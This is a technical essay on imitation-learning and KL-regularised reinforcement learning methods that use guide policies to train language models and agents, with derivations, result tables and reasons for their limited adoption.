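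The prover writes no completions during this training because a separate network, the process advantage verifier, predicts its advantages. To train the verifier, Setlur and colleagues sampled solutions from the prover, cut them at many points, and had the prover complete each partial solution several times. The verifier therefore learned from the prover's partial solutions but had to score the learner's, which is the kind of mismatch that DAgger was meant to remove. Setlur and colleagues name the verifier's errors as a limitation and suggest having the prover write completions during training as a remedy.

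### The value of a step under a KL penalty

AggreVaTe's average estimates how well the guide would do from the current point. For training, it would be more useful to know how well the best possible learner would do from there. That generally requires finding the best learner first, but under a KL penalty the guide's completions are enough. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds an algorithm on this fact.

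The derivation is short. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the KL reference model finishes state $s$ with the completion $y$, let $r(y)$ be the score of the result, and let $q$ be any other distribution over completions. The aim is to choose $q$ to maximise the expected score minus $\eta$ times its KL divergence from $p$. (Here $\eta$ has the role of $\beta$ in the RLHF objective.) Now define a tilted version of $p$ that favours high scores:

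$$p^\star(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\eta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[e^{r(y)/\eta}\big].$$

Writing out the definition of the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(y)]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\eta\log Z-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^\star).$$

Only the last term depends on $q$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero when its two distributions are equal, so the best choice is $q=p^\star$, and its value is

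$$V^\star(s)=\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{r(y)/\eta}\big].$$

The same formula with the next token fixed gives $Q^\star(s,a)$, and the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by $e^{Q^\star(s,a)/\eta}$ and rescales. These results assume that the policy controls the whole completion, which is true for plain text but not for an agent whose commands have random results, since the agent can change its commands but not the odds of each result. Zhou and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem to deterministic problems.

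An example from their paper shows the difference from a plain average. One token always leads to a score of 0.1. After the other, 5 per cent of the reference model's completions score 1 and the rest score 0.

| Valuation | Certain 0.1 | 5% chance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| KL formula, $\eta=1$ | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| KL formula, $\eta=0.1$ | 0.10 | 0.70 |

AggreVaTe would choose the safe token, with its certain score of 0.1. That is correct if the guide will write the rest, but a learner could learn to produce the successful ending every time. Making a 5 per cent event certain requires a divergence of $\ln 20\approx 3$. At $\eta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.3, which leaves 0.7. At $\eta=1$ the penalty would be 3, far more than the reward for success, so the safe token wins. The preferred token changes at an $\eta$ of about 0.73. As $\eta$ grows very large, the formula approaches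 the plain average, and as $\eta$ approaches zero, it approaches the best score that the reference model can reach.

The formula still requires the guide to give good completions some probability. In the two-token example where the guide always wrote X and the best answer was YY, a KL penalty towards that guide would not help, because a completion with zero probability adds nothing to the expectation. Rare successes are also hard to estimate. If each completion has a 5 per cent chance of success, eight completions contain no success about two thirds of the time, and the estimate is then 0. One success among the eight raises it to about 0.79.

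### Q♯ and its descendants

Q♯ keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains a small value model to predict the distribution of scores after each token. These predictions reweight the language model's next-token probabilities, and the resulting combination of the two models is the policy. In each round, this policy writes an answer up to a random position, the unaided reference model finishes it, and the finished answer's score becomes a training label for the value model at that position and all later ones. As in AggreVaTe, the learned policy performs the roll-in and a guide performs the roll-out; here the guide is the KL reference model. Zhou and colleagues identify AggreVaTe and RLGF as related methods.

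The main baseline, CD, reweights the same reference model with the plain average. The table gives the percentage of math problems solved in one attempt with a 1-billion-parameter value model, and the KL divergence from the reference model.

| Model and test | Reference model | CD | Q♯ | KL, CD | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
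| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯'s accuracy was 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than CD's. The MATH test has 500 problems, so its standard errors are about two points, and the accuracy gaps alone are weak evidence. In every row, Q♯ also drifted less than half as far from the reference model as CD did, which is much stronger evidence.

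The example with the certain 0.1 cannot explain this, because answers in these tests score either 0 or 1. For such rewards the KL formula depends only on the probability of success, so it ranks tokens in the same order as the plain average, but it differs from CD in how strongly it favours one token over another. At $\eta=0.1$, the formula doubles the relative weight of a token whose chance of success is 0.02 over one whose chance is 0.01, while CD raises it by only 11 per cent. When the chances are 0.9 and 0.5, the formula multiplies the relative weight by 1.8 and CD multiplies it by 55. CD therefore uses divergence inefficiently, since it hardly changes the token weights when success is unlikely and changes them greatly when success is already likely.

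Two other results help separate the effects of the method's parts. On an artificial task of finding a path through a star-shaped graph, pretraining had taught a model to pick the first branch at random. Standard policy-gradient training left it at chance level, while Q♯ came close to perfect accuracy. CD did about as well as Q♯, so the improvement comes from the separate value model rather than the formula. On the validation sets, a second round of data, the first in which a trained value model helped write the openings, added about one point on each of the two tests. The learner roll-in contributed at most roughly that much, since the second round also added more data.

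Zhou and colleagues prove that a version of Q♯ converges to the best policy under the penalty. Unlike the practical version, it takes a random action at the handover, as AggreVaTe did. The bound also includes the number of possible actions as a factor, so it gives little idea of how much data a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would need.

In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, an overlapping group (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) then used the formula to train the language model itself. The method samples eight reference-model answers to each problem in advance and uses them to compute $V^\star$ for the problem alone. The learner then writes one answer at a time, and a squared loss moves $\eta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for that answer towards its reward minus $V^\star$. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 76.2% on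 the 500-problem MATH test after 11 hours of training, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO after about 20 hours. The method computes a value only at the start of an answer, so it has no learner roll-in and does not score steps.

Brantley and colleagues also depart from their own derivation by setting $\eta$ to 0.5 when they estimate $V^\star$ and to 0.001 when they train. For a problem that the reference model solves a quarter of the time, the estimate is 0.48, but it would be almost 1 with the $\eta$ used in training. The larger $\eta$ makes the estimate smoother and moves it towards a plain average. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) later replaced the fixed reference model with an older copy of the learner, refreshed from time to time. Training on code stayed stable when this copy was up to 400 updates behind.

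### Exact scores for a building controller

Scores based on a few completions are noisy, and using a network to predict the completions adds error. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) avoids both problems in its main experiment. Every five minutes, the language model gpt-oss-20b reads the temperature and carbon dioxide level in four simulated office zones and sets seven dampers, valves and fans. To score a command, the simulator restores a saved state and applies the command for five minutes. The guide, a frozen controller trained with the standard reinforcement learning method TD3, then runs the building until 18:00. Because the simulator is deterministic, a single completion gives the command's exact value under the guide.

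Shioda and colleagues first checked whether TD3's own value network could replace these completions. Over 470 commands in 30 states, its predictions had a correlation of 0.9995 with the exact scores. Yet it gave the best command the highest score in only 7 states, while random picks would have been right in about 2. The network predicted differences between states very well, and these account for most of the variation in the scores, but training compares commands within one state. RLGF relies on a value network for the same kind of comparison, and a good overall fit would not have revealed this problem there either.

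They therefore trained on the exact scores for 200 updates, with 16 answers per state, but this did not help. Over five test days, electricity use rose from 440.7 to 443.6 kWh, and the share of time within the temperature limits fell from 83% to 80%. The TD3 controller used 398.6 kWh and stayed within the limits 98% of the time.

All 30 training states came from TD3's own runs, so the guide did both the roll-in and the roll-out, and the learner never practised recovering from its own mistakes. This is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because the learner's sampled commands showed no lasting improvement even on those states during training. Shioda and colleagues point to the model's poor predictions of how temperature and carbon dioxide respond to a command. Scores can rank the commands the model tries, but they don't show how to change a command to improve it, and 16 tries cover very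 little of a space with seven continuous settings. The team's earlier work on energy storage, which had a small set of possible actions, came within 0.7% of the optimum. The new result comes from one training run, so a longer run or another seed might do better.

### Expert completions as teaching data

The agent methods below also hand control from the learner to the guide, a stronger model, but they do so to produce training examples. The learner then trains on the guide's actions with an ordinary supervised loss. This is imitation learning rather than RLHF, because it uses no reward model, preference data or policy gradient. Any reward is used only to filter the examples.

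*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to fix bugs in software projects. The student model works on a bug until a random turn, up to the thirtieth, and then the expert takes over and finishes the run. Only runs that pass unit tests enter the training set. In one example, the student searches for a bug for 29 turns without finding it, and then the expert finds it, writes a fix and tests it. A full demonstration by the expert would be unlikely to contain such a situation.

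The loss covers only the expert's turns. DR-PO and PrefixRL instead train only on the learner's tokens, because they use reinforcement learning, which can make a bad token less likely. A supervised loss makes every token it covers more likely, so covering the student's turns would make its 29 turns of fruitless searching more likely too. Before the training, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 31.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. It solved 31.8% after training with the student's turns included in the loss, and 40.0% after training without them. For a 7-billion-parameter model on a different set of tasks, including the student's turns made no difference.

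Keeping only the runs that passed the tests was not enough either. Some runs passed after the agent had repeated the same action or read files over and over. These runs made up less than 4% of the data for the larger model, but leaving them in lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

The best evidence for the handover is a comparison with full expert demonstrations. After training on 961 corrected runs and 961 demonstrations, the 32-billion model solved 39.0% of the tasks, 23 tasks more than after training on 2,000 demonstrations. The difference is about one and a half standard errors if one treats the two results as independent. Lauffer and colleagues also compare their best model's 40.0% with the 36.4% they measured when they reran SWE-smith-LM-32B, whose developers had trained it on about 5,000 demonstrations and reported 40.2%. The scores for early, middle and late handovers were 31.0%,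 32.4% and 32.6%, which are too close to support their conclusion that later handovers help more.

Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no guarantee like DAgger's. They collected the openings from a fixed version of the student, so the openings become less typical of the student as it trains. Collecting new openings periodically would fix this.

### DAgger and AggreVaTe for software agents

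In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) collect new data in each of five rounds, using two methods named after the older algorithms DAgger and AggreVaTe. In the DAgger-style method, either the teacher or the student is chosen at random to act at each turn. In the AggreVaTe-style method, the student acts for a random number of turns, up to 40, and the teacher completes the run. In both, the teacher also supplies the action it would have taken in every state visited, and the student trains to reproduce those actions.

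Their strongest baseline is on-policy distillation. In this method the student writes everything, and the teacher only supplies probabilities for the student's tokens. Each token $a$ in state $s$ gets the signal

$$\log\pi^{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the signal is +1.39 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the signal is −2.30 and the token becomes less likely. On average, this reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher in the states that the student visits. The teacher scores the student's tokens but doesn't write any of the output. Its role resembles that of the KL reference model in RLHF, except that the student is trained to move closer to the teacher, not just to stay near it. Some work combines this signal with a task reward. For example, *Guide,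 Then Let Go* (2026) adds it to GRPO with a weight that falls as the student catches up with the teacher, and permanently removes the teacher when the weight reaches zero.

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. Learning is also slow at first, because a weak student's early runs go wrong and the teacher then gives feedback on runs that can no longer succeed. The mixed methods need only the teacher's text, and the teacher can correct a failing run. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 students with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and tested them on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

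| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Supervised, teacher's own runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The DAgger-style method beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points with the two students, and the AggreVaTe-style method beat it by 1.1 points with both. If the results are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the DAgger-style leads are between 1 and 1.5 standard errors and the AggreVaTe-style leads are well under one. A task-by-task comparison might be more decisive because all methods were tested on the same tasks, but the table doesn't include variation between training runs. GRPO's low scores are hard to compare with the others because it trained on 293 tasks, while the other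 methods drew on 2,338.

The learning curves for the 4B student are evidence that distillation starts slowly. After about 3,000 training samples, both mixed methods solved 20 of 100 test tasks and on-policy distillation solved 13. Li and colleagues also measured how far the student's choices differed from the teacher's in states that the student reached itself. With supervised training on the teacher's runs, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and later rose to about 0.126. With the mixed methods, it stayed near 0.10. This is the old problem of correct prefixes. It does not contradict the argument by Foster and colleagues that plain imitation is often enough, since a 4-billion-parameter student probably cannot represent its much larger teacher.

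The methods do a little less than their names suggest. In DAgger, the expert's share of the actions falls towards zero. The paper describes its method the same way, but in its experiments the teacher's share fell from 100% to 60% and stayed there. At 60%, the student acts for five turns in a row only about 1% of the time, so it sees few of the long chains of its own mistakes that motivated DAgger. The student with the best result in the table trained mostly in states its teacher had steered it into.

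The AggreVaTe-style method uses AggreVaTe's handover but not its training on costs. Li and colleagues discard runs that end without a valid submission but otherwise ignore the outcome, and the student copies the teacher's action whether or not it was the best one available. In a closer test of AggreVaTe, the student would try several actions at the handover, the teacher would finish the run after each, and the student would train on the unit test results. Each label would then require a complete run of up to 100 turns, whereas the DAgger-style method needs only one query to the teacher per label.

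## Why the original methods were little used

Both papers by Chang and colleagues came with code, theorems and favourable results, but hardly anyone outside their circle seems to have trained a model with the methods. Chang and colleagues don't appear to have published an explanation, so the possible reasons are mostly inferred, though some fit the evidence much better than others.

### Publications, code and training software

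Wen Sun, the last author of both papers, still listed them as preprints in a 2025 CV, and the dblp bibliography also lists DR-PO as a preprint. The NeurIPS 2023 website has an entry for the RLGF paper by Chang and colleagues, but it is probably for a workshop, since the CV does not list the paper among Sun's conference papers.

Cornell-RL created the public repository for DR-PO on 12 April 2024. As of 3 September 2024, it had not changed since ten minutes after its creation, and its README ended with "More information coming soon...". It had 25 stars and no forks, so nobody had made a copy on GitHub to build on. TRL had 15,353 stars and 2,163 forks in about mid-2025, according to its Ecosyste.ms page, but the comparison is uneven because TRL is a general training library and its count comes from the following year.

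Later researchers have mostly cited the two papers for their ideas and proofs, and have not run the original algorithms. Examples include *Rewarding Progress*, *Q♯*, PrefixRL and POPE.

Most people who train language models with reinforcement learning use an existing framework, so the methods those frameworks include are another measure of uptake. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) examines seven frameworks, including TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. It covers papers from January 2025 to June 2026, so it leaves out RLGF and DR-PO themselves. It lists 13 recent methods that at least three of the frameworks include. These methods change how training clips, weights or filters the learner's answers, and none of them uses a second policy to write part of an answer.

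However, guide roll-ins are probably used more than the frameworks' built-in options suggest. POPE puts the partial solution in the prompt, so a user only has to prepare the prompts and can then train with an ordinary GRPO program. Guide roll-outs also require a second model to generate text during training.

Research on guide roll-ins is also still active. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (October 2026) presents a method that learns how much of a reference solution to give the learner. It measures a prefix by how surprising the text is rather than by its length, since one unexpected step can matter more than a page of routine algebra. It also shares what it learns across questions, because the feedback on a single question is too noisy to rank prefix lengths. So the 2023 and 2024 algorithms saw little use, but one of their two main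 ideas has been fairly successful under other names.

### Most new methods go unused

Most new training methods are little used. Of the 1,598 papers in Pan's study that proposed a general method, 37 (2.3%) had it added to at least one of the seven frameworks. The share added within 180 days fell from 6.9% to 1.3% over five quarters, because the number of papers per quarter rose from 72 to 386 while the number of methods added in that time stayed between five and seven.

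Even at the higher rate, there is only about a 13% chance that the frameworks would include a method from at least one of two unrelated papers. The rate for 2023 may have been different, since there were fewer papers and fewer frameworks then. Still, a method's absence from the frameworks is weak evidence that anything is wrong with it.

Open rejection is rare too. Maintainers publicly declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of the 1,561 methods that no framework included. Most methods are left out because nobody asks for them. For 96% of the 1,561, no discussion in any framework's issues or pull requests cited the paper.

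Pan also compared 31 included methods from 2025 with 150 others from the same year. In each group, 44% of the papers had released code, so releasing TRIL and the DR-PO repository may have done little for adoption. The groups differed more in model size, as 41% of the included papers had trained a model with at least 30 billion parameters, against 10% of the others. The largest learner in the RLGF and DR-PO experiments had 6.9 billion. Pan warns that model size is correlated with resources and team composition, so a larger experiment alone might not have increased adoption much.

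### Small gains over PPO

RLGF's modest results from November 2023 are enough to explain why it was little used. Someone with a working PPO program would have had to add a guide policy and choose a mixing rate for a gain that might not exist.

DR-PO fits this explanation less well. It led PPO by almost eight points over three seeds, and Chang and colleagues found that hyperparameters that worked for PPO also worked for DR-PO. Even so, nobody had forked the code five months later. Readers may have suspected that a better-trained PPO would close the gap, as the stronger baseline in *REBEL* suggests, but there is no sign that anyone checked.

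Later citations slightly support the idea that bigger gains attract more attention. PrefixRL and POPE cite DR-PO but not RLGF, whose PPO++ came first. But DR-PO also had a much fuller theorem, which may explain those citations as much as its eight-point gain does. PrefixRL needed a proof to build on, and in the DR-PO paper, Chang and colleagues themselves describe PPO++ as having "no detailed theoretical investigation".

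### A guide that knew little the learner didn't

Chang and colleagues argued that ordinary policy-gradient methods struggle with the huge number of possible texts, and that a guide narrows the search. In RLHF, supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed it. The learner starts as the SFT model, writes passable summaries, and gets a different score for nearly every one. If half of its answers count as good, about 99% of groups of eight contain both good and bad answers, so a guide can hardly raise that share. In the earlier example, where the learner solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the share is 0.8%, and a guide can raise it a lot.

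The renewed use of guide roll-ins on hard reasoning problems is consistent with this. Setlur and colleagues note that models often stick to a wrong overall plan no matter how many attempts they get, so a better opening helps more than extra sampling.

Like PPO++, PrefixRL often uses the learner's own starting model as its guide, but it keeps only the successful attempts. A similar filter would have been easy to add in 2023. The SFT model could have written eight summaries, and the one the reward model scored highest could have been cut short to make an opening. Chang and colleagues didn't test this. If it had worked, the problem with PPO++ would have been more that it didn't filter the guide's summaries than that it used the wrong guide.

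*Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) gives a different reason why an SFT guide might add little. It trains a model to continue solutions begun by smaller, weaker models. Most of these openings gave no real help or pointed in the wrong direction, yet training on them improved the results. The paper concludes that the openings help by moving the learner away from its usual reasoning. If so, an SFT model would be a poor guide for a learner that started as its copy, because its openings would follow the learner's usual reasoning.

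The paper's numbers only partly bear this out. The scores are percentages of problems solved, apparently with the same Qwen2.5-7B learner throughout.

| Source of the openings | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.01 | 70.71 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.15 | 69.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.88 | 67.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.12 | 68.79 |

With 128 attempts, both outside families beat both Qwen models, as the paper's account predicts. But Llama's openings were only 0.3 points better than Qwen2.5-7B's, and with one attempt the smaller Qwen model beat Llama. An unfamiliar guide may help somewhat, but these gaps are too small to explain why a whole approach succeeds or fails.

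DR-PO is the main evidence against this explanation. Its learner also began as an SFT model that could already summarise, yet human-written openings still seemed to help a lot. If the gain is real, guide roll-ins can be useful in RLHF when the text comes from a better source than the SFT model. The single-seed test with GPT-3 as the guide suggests otherwise.

### From PPO to DPO and GRPO

RLGF and DR-PO were designed to improve PPO just as researchers were developing alternatives to it. DPO came out in May 2023, a month before RLGF, and GRPO in February 2024, two months before DR-PO. DPO soon became prominent enough that the RLGF group listed it first among the algorithms planned for its own library, TRIL. In mid-2025, the TRL library's description listed DPO alongside supervised fine-tuning and PPO.

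In the original form of DPO, the learner generates no answers during training, so a guide policy has nothing to begin or finish. Chang and colleagues suggested that dataset resets might be useful in newer versions that do generate answers.

By 2026 the field had shifted again. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) finds that methods without a value network dominate current practice. Nearly all methods judge an answer by its actual final score, and the survey describes using learned predictions instead as largely unexplored.

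This is a problem for AggreVaTeD and LOLS, which use a value network to estimate the guide's advantages. Without one, they would have to go back to trying alternatives directly. Suppose a learner writes the first 500 tokens of a 1,000-token answer and tries eight next tokens, and the guide finishes the answer after each. The two models generate about 4,500 tokens to compare eight options for a single token. GRPO would generate 8,000 tokens for eight full answers and train on all of them, although it gives every token in an answer the same credit.

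Guide roll-ins don't have this difficulty because an opening can become part of the prompt, even for an algorithm like RLOO that treats the whole answer as one action. The only complication is that all the answers in a group should continue the same opening. DR-PO's code draws a new cutting point for every sample, which would distort GRPO's advantages. If half the group starts from openings that usually lead to a score of 0.8 and half from openings that usually lead to 0.4, the group average is 0.6. An ordinary continuation of a good opening then gets an advantage of +0.2 solely because of its opening. POPE avoids this by using one fixed prefix per problem.

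The move away from PPO therefore explains the neglect of guide roll-outs much better than the neglect of guide roll-ins. The move was also incomplete, since Yang and colleagues still name PPO and GRPO as the dominant methods in training pipelines. Anyone who stayed with PPO could have used PPO++ or DR-PO.

A more basic obstacle may be that few researchers think of the starting point as a choice. Yang and colleagues list the decisions involved in defining a training problem: the reward, the states, the actions, when an answer ends, and how to discount later rewards. They do not include where an answer begins, though some restart methods might fall under their separate heading of curriculum learning.

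Even for problems on which all attempts fail, dynamic sampling is a simpler option than a guide. It drops groups whose attempts all fail or all succeed and draws other problems instead. Six of the seven frameworks in Pan's study include it. It works well if there are plenty of problems that the learner sometimes solves, but it skips the hardest ones, where PrefixRL and POPE are most useful.

### Learning directly from a stronger model

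Anyone who has a much stronger model can also train the learner on its text or probabilities, which is called distillation. Chang and colleagues distinguished RLGF from distillation, writing that they wanted to use the guide's text to narrow the search and then go beyond the guide, rather than replicate it. They already knew of Orca, a smaller model that had learned from GPT-4's written reasoning.

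Developers of large models have since made heavy use of distillation. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason. The model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after supervised training on text from R1, and 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning alone. The Qwen3 report from the same year found that on-policy distillation gave an 8-billion-parameter model better scores than reinforcement learning did, with about a tenth of the GPU time.

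Distillation gives more detailed feedback than a reward, because a teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token of a 1,000-token answer, while a reward is one number for the whole answer. Distillation is also easier to set up when the teacher only writes text, because a developer can collect the text in advance and then train the student with an ordinary supervised program. Even the recent agent methods that use the names DAgger and AggreVaTe train the student to copy the teacher's actions.

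This probably explains why few people tried RLGF with a large guide. It can't explain why few used PPO++ with an SFT guide, because the learner starts as a copy of that guide and has nothing to gain from distilling it. The POPE experiments with human solutions also showed that copying good text is not always the better way to use it. A laboratory whose best model is the one in training has no stronger model to distil.

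### The cost of a second writer

Chang and colleagues anticipated the objection that a guide complicates training. They wrote in 2023 that their methods "introduce little overhead on computation and memory compared to PPO", especially with LoRA adapters. If the frozen model under the adapters is the SFT model, switching the adapters off gives the guide without extra memory. Chang and colleagues also claimed that DR-PO needs no additional computation or memory, which is believable given how its restarts work.

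The claim about RLGF holds less well now. Pan notes that TRL sets the KL coefficient to zero by default, and without the KL penalty, training doesn't require keeping the SFT model in memory. A separate 7-billion-parameter guide would then add about 14 gigabytes of weights at the usual precision.

Generating text is also slower than scoring it, so training programs often use specialised software such as vLLM to generate the learner's text. A live guide would need a second copy of that software, or the guide and learner would have to alternate using one copy.

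Restarting an agent partway through a task, even without a live guide, requires restoring the state of the computer as well as the conversation, because the agent may have edited files and run commands. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) does this by running the saved actions again, which rebuilds the files, the tool outputs and the conversation before the learner takes over. The saved actions are left out of the loss. Replaying them avoids storing a snapshot of the whole machine, but it takes time, and a command that gives a different result the second time could lead to a different state.

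Pan's comparison gives some indirect support to the idea that complexity was an obstacle. The main change was a new training stage or an additional model in 26% of the included papers and 53% of the others. It was a change to a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in 29% of the included papers and 9% of the others. The amount of code may not be the reason, though, because the contributions that added these small changes to the frameworks were about as long as those that added a new loss term.

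AggreVaTeD and LOLS need a guide policy that generates text during training, and that complexity is a convincing reason not to use them. DR-PO's restarts take a few dozen lines of Python, so complexity hardly justifies avoiding it.

### A small group that moved on

Four of RLGF's five authors also worked on DR-PO. Within the year, six of DR-PO's seven authors were promoting another algorithm, *REBEL*, which replaces PPO's update and uses no guide. Sun's CV lists *REBEL* as a NeurIPS 2024 paper, along with a follow-up preprint on multi-turn conversations.

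Sun presented the restart idea in a 2024 talk as a specialised algorithm that could outperform PPO. But a method usually needs other people to adopt it. Pan counted 70 cases of a framework adding a method that is now in three or more frameworks. Named people outside the author list made 40 of these additions, and the papers' authors made only six. Authors play a larger part in getting a method into its first framework. Of the 38 recent methods in exactly one framework, an author committed 13.

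It is unclear whether the group's departure caused the lack of interest or resulted from it. Chang and colleagues may have moved on because nobody was using their methods, or because *REBEL* looked more promising. The reception of the DR-PO code can't explain its state, because the last change came ten minutes after the repository was created, before anyone could have tried it.
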